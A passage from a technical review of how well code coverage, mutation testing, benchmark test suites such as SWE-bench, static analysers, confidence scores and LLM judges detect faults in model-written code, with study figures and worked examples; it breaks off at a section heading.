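The best-known study of this question is Inozemtseva and Holmes's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They sampled suites of various sizes from the tests of large Java projects and measured effectiveness by mutation score, the share of small, deliberately introduced faults that a suite detects. When they ignored size, suites with higher coverage were clearly more effective, but larger suites usually run more code and detect more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage gave little extra information. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but shouldn't be used as a quality target.

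*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, was more favorable to coverage. It argued that developers usually have a single test suite to judge and rarely choose between several for one program. Across many open-source projects, it found that statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, predicted mutation kills better than branch or path coverage did. The two papers addressed different questions, so both results can be right. Both studies used mutants in place of real bugs.

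*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 analysis with model-written tests and real bugs. The study used 318 Java methods, each with a buggy version and the developers' fix. It ran eleven models, two of them both with and without reasoning. Each of these 13 setups wrote one test suite from each version of each method, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

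For suites that the models wrote from the fixed code, how closely coverage tracked bug detection depended on what was compared. Across the 13 model settings, average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For statement coverage, the correlation was 0.62. The plain mutation score also reached 0.86, so it was no better an indicator than branch coverage, which takes much less computation. When every suite had ten tests, the correlation for branch coverage was still 0.86. Suite size mattered less than in the 2014 study, perhaps because a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, while the suites in the 2014 study were samples of different sizes from one pool.

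Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found a weaker correlation between coverage and bug detection when they looked at one model at a time. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 methods and compared each set's coverage with the share of bugs that its suites detected. The correlations were typically below 0.2, so coverage accounted for less than about 4% of the variation. The strong result across models rests on only thirteen points and may reflect general ability, since a model that is good at testing probably covers more branches and also writes better assertions. Coverage could then help someone choose a model to write tests, but it would be little help in deciding which of that model's suites to trust.

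When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison, partly because they often treated the bug as intended behaviour and wrote assertions that required it. Mutation score was no help, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the current program, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. Writing tests from possibly buggy code is the more relevant setting for someone checking newly generated code, who doesn't yet know whether it is right. The first setting resembles regression testing, where developers trust the current version and want to catch mistakes in later changes.

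### When every suite is near 100%

Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, report an even weaker relationship. They used four prompts to ask ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for tests of 100 Python classes (bundles of related functions and data). Just over half of the 4,000 suites ran well enough for the mutation tool to finish. Among those, mutation score correlated at 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage.

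These results are limited evidence about coverage in general, because median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. When almost all suites have the same coverage, coverage can't explain why some kill more mutants than others. The study doesn't show whether raising coverage from 40% to 90% would help. It does show that coverage is no longer useful for ranking suites once they all reach 100%, which current models often achieve on small classes.

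The human-written suites executed 99.4% of lines on average but killed 88.3% of mutants. Some of the remaining 11.7% may have been equivalent mutants, but unless nearly all of them were, these suites executed many inserted faults without detecting them. Among the model-written suites, those with more tests tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), though this may be because some models write long suites and others short ones.

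### Faults that tests trigger and still accept

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A fault is triggered if some test makes the faulty program's output differ from that of a reference program, which corresponds to the first three conditions. It is detected if the test's own oracle also flags the output.

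Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks, and 73,785 were faulty. Many of the faults were easy to find, and about 16% showed up in more than 99% of tests. The researchers discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept the remaining fault that was hardest to find for each model and task, which left 6,066.

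For each of these, they started with a pool of model-written tests and picked tests at random, keeping one only if it raised the measure under study. They stopped when the selected tests scored as high as the whole pool, and repeated the process 100 times. The average results were:

| Tests selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 1–2% |
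| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1–2% |

Roughly two-thirds of the faults never affected an output, even though the suites matched the coverage of all the available tests combined. The tests detected only about one in twenty of the faults that did affect an output. In the other cases, a test ran the program on an input that produced a wrong output, but the test still passed. The models were shown the faulty code when they wrote these tests, which probably explains much of the failure to detect these faults.

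According to the abstract, mutation testing marginally outperforms the coverage measures, but branch coverage had the highest average for triggering. Mutation testing generally did best on the BigCodeBench benchmark but did worse than branch coverage on MBPP. Hamidi and colleagues also found that selecting tests by any of the three measures was little better than picking them at random.

The team deliberately kept faults that tests seldom trigger, and half of the programs came from task descriptions that other researchers had intentionally made ambiguous or incomplete, so the detection rates don't estimate how often tests catch ordinary mistakes. The results suggest that, for hard faults in this kind of code, better assertions could improve detection more than higher coverage could. With perfect oracles, the same inputs would have detected all the triggered faults, which made up more than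 30% of the total.

### What an unexecuted line shows

High coverage does not show whether the last three of the four conditions are met. Low coverage is more informative because a test must meet the first condition, running the faulty code, to expose the fault.

Li and colleagues measured coverage around the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PROBE, starts with a wrong version of a repair that passes the existing tests. It has a model write new tests that the correct repair passes and the wrong version fails. PROBE then rewrites the correct repair without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and discards any new test that fails on the rewritten code. It produced 1,014 usable tests for 211 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

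On those 211 issues, the original tests executed an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patched region, which is usually the whole function that the repair changes. With the new tests, line coverage rose to 51.6% and branch coverage rose from 41.7% to 51.2%. PROBE selects issues whose tests have a demonstrable gap, so these are not averages for the whole benchmark.

On average, then, the original tests never ran 59.2% of the lines in the region. A developer could have replaced any one of those lines with a deliberate crash, and every test would still have passed. Coverage therefore limits the chance of finding a fault. If a fault is on a single line, and every line is equally likely to contain it, a suite that runs 40.8% of the lines has at most a 40.8% chance of exposing it, however good its assertions are. A suite with 100% coverage has no such limit but can still miss a fault, as the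 two-test suite for `smaller` does.

An unexecuted line shows the developer where the test results provide no evidence. It often also points to an input to try next, as the skipped `return False` does in the correct leap-year function. It isn't evidence that the code is wrong, because the line may handle an error that is hard to provoke in a test or a case that can never occur.

Many gaps leave no such trace. Li and colleagues examined 77 of the issues with surviving wrong versions and sorted them by the reason the tests had failed to catch them:

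| Weakness in the existing tests | Issues |
|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 |
| Some paths through the repair not executed | 15 |
| Weak assertions | 13 |
| Missing environmental conditions, such as a password already set | 6 |

Only the 15 issues in the second row are gaps in execution by definition. A coverage report might reveal some of the 43 issues with too few inputs, where an untried value would have run code that the tests never reached. In others, the tests already run the code and lack only the value. For example, one repair had to pass several security settings to a database program, but the test tried only one. PROBE's new tests also contained more assertions, an average of 5.18 per issue compared with 2.31 in the developers' tests. They rejected some of the agents' repairs that the original tests had accepted, but because assertions increased along with coverage, those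 rejections can't all be attributed to coverage.

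## How often code that passed its tests turns out to be wrong

Researchers can estimate how often code that passed its tests is wrong by running stronger tests on it and measuring the share that fails. The estimate is too low if the stronger tests still miss faults, and too high if they reject correct code.

### Short functions and contest problems

Liu, Xia and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Their tool, EvalPlus, enlarged HumanEval's test suite by altering existing inputs according to their type, for instance removing or repeating an item in a list. The suite grew to about 80 times its original size, and pass rates fell by 15%, according to Ma and colleagues.

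The paper doesn't specify whether the pass rate fell by 15 percentage points or by 15% of the earlier rate. If it fell by 15% of the earlier rate, about 15 of every 100 accepted programs failed the larger suite. If it fell by 15 percentage points, the share was higher. For example, a fall from 75% to 60% would mean that a fifth of the accepted programs failed.

HumanEval has too few tests per problem, and some later benchmarks have many more. One of these, LiveCodeBench, uses programming-contest problems. It uses a language model to generate a large number of test inputs and a correct solution to produce the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

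Ma and colleagues don't state how many solutions they submitted to get those percentages, so 40% could be two failures out of five. They also don't state which models wrote the solutions or how they chose them, and they give no figure for easy problems. LeetCode rejects programs that run too slowly as well as those that give wrong answers, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The experiment shows that LiveCodeBench accepted some faulty solutions, but not how common they are.

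In another comparison in the same paper, which has a clearer basis, Ma and colleagues graded several models on 101 AtCoder contest problems, first with LiveCodeBench's tests and then with tests from their own method, which targets likely mistakes. The average share of problems a model solved at its first attempt was 9.56% lower, in relative terms, under the new tests, and two models swapped places in the ranking. The two suites may give different results for more programs than this drop suggests, because programs that failed only LiveCodeBench's tests would offset programs that failed only the new ones.

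### Repairs to real software

A repair to a large program can fix the reported problem and break something else. Most audits of such repairs use SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of code changes) to resolve the issue. SWE-bench then runs at least one test that failed before the project developers' own fix and passed after it. Where possible, it also runs tests that passed before the fix and should still pass. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out issues with unsuitable tests or vague descriptions, and the 500 that remained make up SWE-bench Verified.

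Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. When the researchers ran the projects' other test files too, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed, not counting unstable tests and tests of coding style. One of the 68 changed how Django writes session data in an older format, apparently in a way that Django's existing function for reading that format can't handle.

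The projects already had tests that could catch these 68 patches, but the benchmark didn't run them. Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for faults that no existing test would catch. It runs the project's tests to find functions that the changes could affect. It then shows GPT-4o-mini the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on both versions and discards the unstable ones.

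PatchDiff found a valid test that distinguishes the agent's patch from the developers' for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests would have caught only 45 of those 260. Wang and colleagues also tried two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither produced a distinguishing test for any of them, while PatchDiff did for 56. The comparison is unfair to the ordinary generators, though, because technical problems kept Pynguin from writing any tests for 130 of the 133 patches and CoverUp for 93.

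### How one wrong patch passed

One patch that PatchDiff flagged was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy does not allow points in the plane to have imaginary coordinates. Its check raised an error if any coordinate `a` was a number and its imaginary part, `im(a)`, counted as true.

For a real number such as 1, the imaginary part, `im(1)`, is zero, which Python treats as false, so SymPy accepted the point. But when users switched evaluation off, SymPy left expressions unsimplified. `im(1)` then stayed an expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy rejected the point (1, 2) with an error about imaginary coordinates.

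The developers replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only if SymPy can tell that the imaginary part isn't zero. An agent called CodeStory put the whole check under a new condition, `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when evaluation is off. The two patches give these results, where i is the imaginary unit:

| Point | Evaluation | Developers' patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
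| (1, 2) | On | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | On | Rejects | Rejects |
| (1, 2) | Off | Accepts | Accepts |
| (i, 1) | Off | Rejects | Accepts |

The issue concerned the third row, which CodeStory's patch handles correctly. PatchDiff's test covered the fourth row. The fault appears only when a coordinate is imaginary and evaluation is switched off, a combination missing from the benchmark's tests for this issue. A coverage report wouldn't have shown the gap, because tests of the first three rows execute every branch of the patched check.

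### Missed faults and disputed requirements

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand, comparing each with the issue, the project's code and the test results:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Six worked for only some of the inputs the issue covered. Three included an unnecessary, harmful change, and two had plain coding errors, such as a reference to an undefined name. All 22 are missed faults, because each violates a requirement that is clear from the issue or the existing program.

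One of the 51 uncertain patches was for an issue in which Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user saved a figure object to a file. The agent's patch and the developers' patch both stop the crash. When the user loads the figure again, the developers' version still gives access to its drawing surface, while the agent's version leaves the field for it empty. The issue description doesn't cover what should happen on loading, so Wang and colleagues couldn't call either behaviour wrong, and a stronger test would only enforce the developers' choice.

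Agents' patches in the sample also tended to do more than the developers' patches. In 21 of the 77, the difference came from behaviour that only the agent had added or changed, such as handling for an extra special case, while in four it came from a change that only the developers had made. Extra handling can make a program more robust, but 8 of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because of faulty additions.

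If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 flagged patches are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the developers' wider tests without PatchDiff flagging them. The total is about 97 incorrect patches out of 877, or 11%, and the sample's margin of error gives a range of about 8% to 14%. If all the uncertain patches were incorrect too, the figure would be about 31%. Most of the doubt about the error share therefore comes from unclear requirements, which better test inputs can't resolve. The 11% also excludes any faults that GPT-4o-mini failed to expose.

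### New tests and misread results

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for issues whose tests were inadequate. They had GPT-4o choose where to add a new test in the project's code and then write it. Whenever an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the test and the patches. The team found 36 issues with inadequate tests, 26 in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues that partly overlaps with Verified.

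One issue was a request to make seaborn, another plotting library, handle missing data when it fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The original test had missing values in both columns. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each column separately, and its code stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The code passed the original test but fails when only x has a missing value. The length check also misses cases where x is missing in one row and y in a different row. The shortened columns then have equal lengths, but some x values no longer line up with their own y values.

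For the 23 issues in SWE-bench Lite, the benchmark had accepted 599 patches, and 170 of them (28%) failed the new tests. For the 26 in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 (16%) failed. Both percentages cover only patches for issues with known gaps in their tests, so they don't estimate the share of accepted patches that are wrong across the whole benchmark and can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 11%.

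Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test names and results from the printed log. Some Django tests print their name on one line, and a description and the result on the next, so the benchmark recorded the description, for example "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting such mistakes changed the records for more than half of the issues in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. It also showed that 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had wrongly counted as passes.

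Some patches failed both the new tests and the corrected reading. Counting each patch once, there were 176 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed the rankings of 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both scored 53.6%.

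### Tests that target plausible mistakes

A later study with some of the same researchers, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found many more wrong patches. It used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first stage, the model writes tests from the issue, the developers' patch and the existing tests, then revises any test that seems to depend on incidental details of that patch. Next, SWE-ABS identifies the nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests to run any of those lines that the suite has missed.

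In the second stage, GPT-5 writes subtly wrong versions of the developers' patch that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the correct patch. If a wrong version also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a further test to catch it. If a version that the models judge equivalent fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests that rejected it. In a comparison on 100 versions, the models' votes had 98% agreement with human judgements.

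The strengthened suite rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent, TRAE, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while live-SWE-agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved from second to first. All 30 agents changed position, though some of the gaps were tiny. Fourth and fifth place differed by 0.2 points, or one issue out of 500.

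Running more of the code added little to this result. The model's initial tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 issues. Adding tests for lines those had missed raised that number to 198, and adding tests written to catch the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. This fits the earlier evidence that tests can run faulty code without exposing the fault.

The researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error:

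| Error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of value | 7 |
| Mishandled boundary, such as an empty input | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Many of the incomplete fixes handle the main case but miss an unusual one, so edge cases account for more of the total than the boundary row shows. One example from that row involves Sphinx, a documentation tool that turns parsed Python back into text. An agent changed it to print `A[1, 2]` without extra parentheses around the two numbers. The patch removes the parentheses from every group, including an empty one, so Sphinx prints the legal expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. The original tests didn't include an empty group.

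SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks in four programming languages, has similar gaps in its tests. On a sample of 150 tasks, SWE-ABS found at least one wrong accepted patch for 97, and the average score fell by 16.5 points. The best agent at the time solved only 45.9% of the full benchmark, so a benchmark can be difficult without having thorough tests. The 97 out of 150 isn't directly comparable with the 251 out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved, while the 500 may include tasks with no accepted patch to reject.

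### Comparing the audits

The repair audits give very different percentages, partly because they divide by different things:

| Check | Accepted patches examined | Wrong or rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| Developer tests, PatchDiff and manual review (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | about 97 (estimate) | 11% |
| UTBoost's new tests, SWE-bench Lite | 599, weak issues only | 170 | 28% |
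| UTBoost's new tests, SWE-bench Verified | 584, weak issues only | 92 | 16% |
| UTBoost, rerun for the SWE-ABS study | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |

The last two rows cover the same patches, so the difference between them comes entirely from the second check. Someone who had only UTBoost's results could have concluded that 99% of the accepted patches were right. An audit that finds few faults is weak evidence that code is correct unless there is reason to think its tests would have found the faults that were there.

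The gap between 11% and 19.8% is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues studied three agents, while Yu, Cao and colleagues studied 30, most of them newer, and used a much stronger model to write tests. Wang and colleagues also counted a patch as wrong only if they could justify the verdict from the issue or the project, whereas the SWE-ABS count includes every patch that fails the strengthened suite.

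None of these percentages is a miss rate, since that calculation also needs the number of wrong patches that the original tests caught. Yu, Cao and colleagues published scores for models that all worked through a simple command line, and those scores allow a rough estimate. Claude 4.5 Opus failed the original tests on 25.6% of the 500 issues, and the stronger tests rejected its patches on another 16.4%. If all of those patches were wrong, the original tests missed 16.4 out of 42.0, or 39%. The same calculation for three other models gives:

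| Model | Accepted by original tests | Accepted, then rejected by SWE-ABS | Error share among accepted patches | Miss rate of original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 2.4% | 30% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 6.4% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 15.2% | 25% | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 16.4% | 22% | 39% |

Every row uses the same original tests, but their miss rate rises steeply with the model's ability. This would happen if stronger models mainly avoid the mistakes that tests catch easily. The share of patches accepted rises ninefold, while the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls only from 30% to 22%. These figures are rough because they assume a patch is wrong whenever either test suite rejects it.

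### When the stronger tests are wrong

Stronger tests sometimes reject correct code. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 issues and found that the tests for 53 issues enforced details of the developers' patches. In one issue, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The developers fixed the crash but also limited the displayed text to 42 characters, which wasn't part of the issue. A new test enforced that limit, so it would reject a patch that fixed the crash but showed more text.

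The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they left out the 53 issues instead, the suite still rejected 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15.2%, so the known over-strict tests can't explain most of the result. The researchers report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of issues with over-strict tests (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

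Some of the remaining rejections are also disputable. One issue was a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches didn't, and they failed a new test that used a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count this as a missed fault, since the other program needs text. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. If Django only has to support text passwords, the number isn't a valid input and those patches are correct.

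The effect of such mistakes on an audit is easy to calculate if their frequency is known. Let e be the true error share among accepted patches, d the share of wrong patches that the stronger tests reject, and f the share of correct patches that they reject. The audit then rejects a share of

e × d + (1 − e) × f.

If the stronger tests catch 80% of wrong patches and never reject a correct one, a rejection share of 19.8% means that about 25% of accepted patches are wrong. If they catch the same 80% but also reject 5% of correct patches, the true error share is almost exactly 19.8%, because the wrong patches they miss and the correct ones they reject cancel out. If they reject 10% of correct patches, it is about 14%. Nobody has measured how often SWE-ABS catches wrong patches or rejects correct ones when the patches come from agents, so the true share could be higher or lower than 19.8%.

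A benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing flaws in its design and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 issues that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That percentage can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail issues with overly strict tests.

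OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

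Some flawed tests lowered scores by failing correct code, because they were too strict or enforced requirements that the instructions left out. In one task, the instructions showed a line of a table of contents with one leading space, but the held-out tests required two, so a program that followed the instructions exactly would fail. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, which raised scores by letting incomplete code pass.

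Insufficient tests were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and 4.1% according to the agent review. SWE-ABS found a wrong accepted patch for a far larger share of tasks, 97 out of 150 (65%). The two studies measured different things. OpenAI looked for the main reason a task was broken, and only among the 286 tasks its filter had flagged, while SWE-ABS counted any task where at least one accepted patch failed a new test.

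Overly strict tests don't make accepted code any safer unless they also catch more faults. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and the test suite accepts 20 of those along with all 800 correct programs, so about 2.4% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the suite also rejects 200 correct programs because of an arbitrary spacing rule, it accepts only 620 programs, including the same 20 wrong ones, and the share that is wrong rises to 3.2%.

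## Checks that read the code without running it

Unlike a test suite, a check that reads the program's text isn't tied to a list of inputs, so in principle it can find a fault that no test would trigger. It does need some other basis for calling a behaviour wrong, and that basis differs from one check to the next:

| Check | Takes in | Puts out | Result for `return year % 4 == 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
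| Type checker | Code and its type declarations | Places where the types conflict | No error |
| Static analyser | Code and general rules about code | Warnings about possible violations | No warning |
| Confidence score | Several programs a model wrote for one task | A number | High if nearly all of them omit the century rule |
| Model judge | Task description and code | A verdict, often with reasons | "Wrong", if the judge thinks of a year like 1900 |

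### Type checkers and static analysers

A type checker confirms that the code uses each value as its type allows. The faulty leap-year line passes, and so would a line that always returned True. If a declaration says a value can be a string or nothing, many checkers flag code that handles only the string. They can catch this missing case because a developer wrote it into the declaration, but ordinary types can't express a rule about century years.

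Some static analysers cover all inputs at once. One method, symbolic execution, replaces each input with a symbol, follows the paths through the code, and records the conditions for taking each one. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that suits this kind of reasoning. A C program takes a whole number that can't be negative and subtracts 2 until it reaches zero. This works for even numbers, but an odd number reaches 1, and subtracting 2 then wraps round to a huge odd number, so the loop never ends. An analyser can establish this without knowing what the program is for, because it only has to check whether the program stops.

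Whether a missing century rule is a bug depends on what the program is for. An analyser could find the failure on 1900 if a developer told it to check that the function returns False for every year divisible by 100 but not by 400, but a developer who can write that check has already thought of the missing case.

An analyser can also report nothing because it didn't finish checking the code. Bayer and colleagues ran a symbolic execution tool called Soteria on about a million C files and got usable results for roughly 34,000. The tool couldn't parse some varieties of C and stops exploring paths after a set limit, and some files had little to analyse.

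### Confidence scores

If a model writes much the same program every time, it may be more likely to be right. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, built a filter called HonestCoder on this idea. It samples 20 programs for one task and compares every pair on their text, their grammatical structure, the way values flow between variables, and a numerical summary of their meaning. The confidence score is the average similarity:

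confidence = (sum of the similarities of all ordered pairs) / (20 × 19).

If the score is above a threshold, HonestCoder shows the code to the developer. Otherwise it reports that it can't solve the task. On 2,265 Python and Java tasks, the score was better than earlier methods at separating tasks that four small models could solve from those they couldn't.

The score doesn't take the specification into account, though, so programs that agree on a wrong answer can score as high as programs that agree on the right one. Suppose 18 of the 20 leap-year programs omit the century rule and two include it. If programs of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and programs of different kinds 0.5, the score is 0.91, the same as if 18 included the rule and two omitted it. An even split, which would be a useful warning, gives 0.74. Occasional mistakes lower the score, but it stays high when the model makes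 the same mistake nearly every time.

### What a model judge has to get right

A model judge can compare the code with the task description, which none of the other checks in the table does. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code written by ChatGPT, mostly using faults that paid reviewers had planted in it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The critic caught substantially more planted faults than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also reported faults that didn't exist, and its longer critiques tended to include more real faults and more false ones. Reviewers working with the critic found about as many real faults as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

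To reject the faulty leap-year line for the right reason, a judge has to work out that "leap year" means the full Gregorian rule, think of a year like 1900, trace the code to see that it returns True, and recognise that the rule requires False. A mistake at any step can let the fault through. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the judge finds the fault about 66% of the time (0.9^4).

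Two studies looked at the mistakes judges make when they accept faulty code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examined up to 15 such cases for each of eight models. Bayer and colleagues asked 14 models whether C programs had properties such as memory safety, then used a language model to sort the 1,069 violations the judges missed.

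A vague description makes the requirement hard to work out, and this was the problem in 27% of the cases that Crupi and colleagues analysed. In another 32%, the judge lacked information about other code that a correct function would have to use.

The largest group, 37%, was "uncaught wrong behaviour". In one example, the function lacked a check for null (missing) values, although the description asked for one. So a judge can overlook a rare case even when the specification names it. Bayer and colleagues likewise found that 44% of the misses came from overlooking the edge case that triggers the violation.

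Another 19% of their misses came from incorrect reasoning about the code. Given the program that subtracts 2, Mistral Large 3 identified that the number wraps round but concluded that it must eventually reach zero. Tracing is even harder when the code calls functions the judge can't read. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a judge that used the names of library functions to guess what they do.

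A judge can also complete the first three steps and still accept the program. In 27% of the misses, the models identified the bug and then argued that it was harmless.

### Errors in both directions

Judges also reject correct code, and a change that reduces one kind of error often increases the other. Crupi and colleagues asked their eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, then compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions but rejected 54% of the correct ones.

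Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested three models on correct solutions only. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o recognised 52.4% of HumanEval's reference solutions as correct. The figure fell to 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 11.0% when it had to explain and repair any fault. With the longest prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure fell from 78.0% to 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 59.1% to 53.0%. A different prompt, which had the model describe the requirement and the code separately before comparing them, raised GPT-4o's figure to 85.4%. Because the study contained no faulty code, this gain could reflect better judgement or a greater tendency to say yes.

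The same researchers added a faulty version of each program in a second study. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report these error rates on HumanEval, where the full prompt asks for a verdict, an explanation and a repair:

| Judge | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, full prompt | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, full prompt |
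|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% |

The full prompt made every judge stricter. GPT-4o rejected the four faulty programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. For example, it made Mistral Small more lenient, and the model accepted 14.6% of the faulty programs.

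The exact rejection rates don't seem very stable. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of HumanEval's solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study. Some of the rejections may have been right, since 21 of the 164 reference solutions failed a much larger test suite. But even if GPT-4o had correctly rejected all 21 in the 2026 study, it would still have wrongly rejected 22 programs with the verdict-only prompt and 99 with the full prompt.

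Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these rejections across their three benchmarks by reason. Nearly half were for supposedly faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, and 13.2% on a boundary mistake that the code didn't make. Frequent false alarms about edge cases make it harder for a developer to notice a real one.

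The judges in Jin and Chen's study accepted far less faulty code than GPT-4-turbo did in Crupi and colleagues' study. They were mostly newer models, but the two studies also used different kinds of faults. Jin and Chen used known defects, many of them deliberately inserted into correct code, while Crupi and colleagues mostly used programs in which models had made their own mistakes. When Crupi and colleagues inserted small faults into functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted, both models rejected at least 88% of the results. However, GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, so it may have rejected some of the faulty versions simply because the code had changed.

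### Why overall accuracy can hide missed faults

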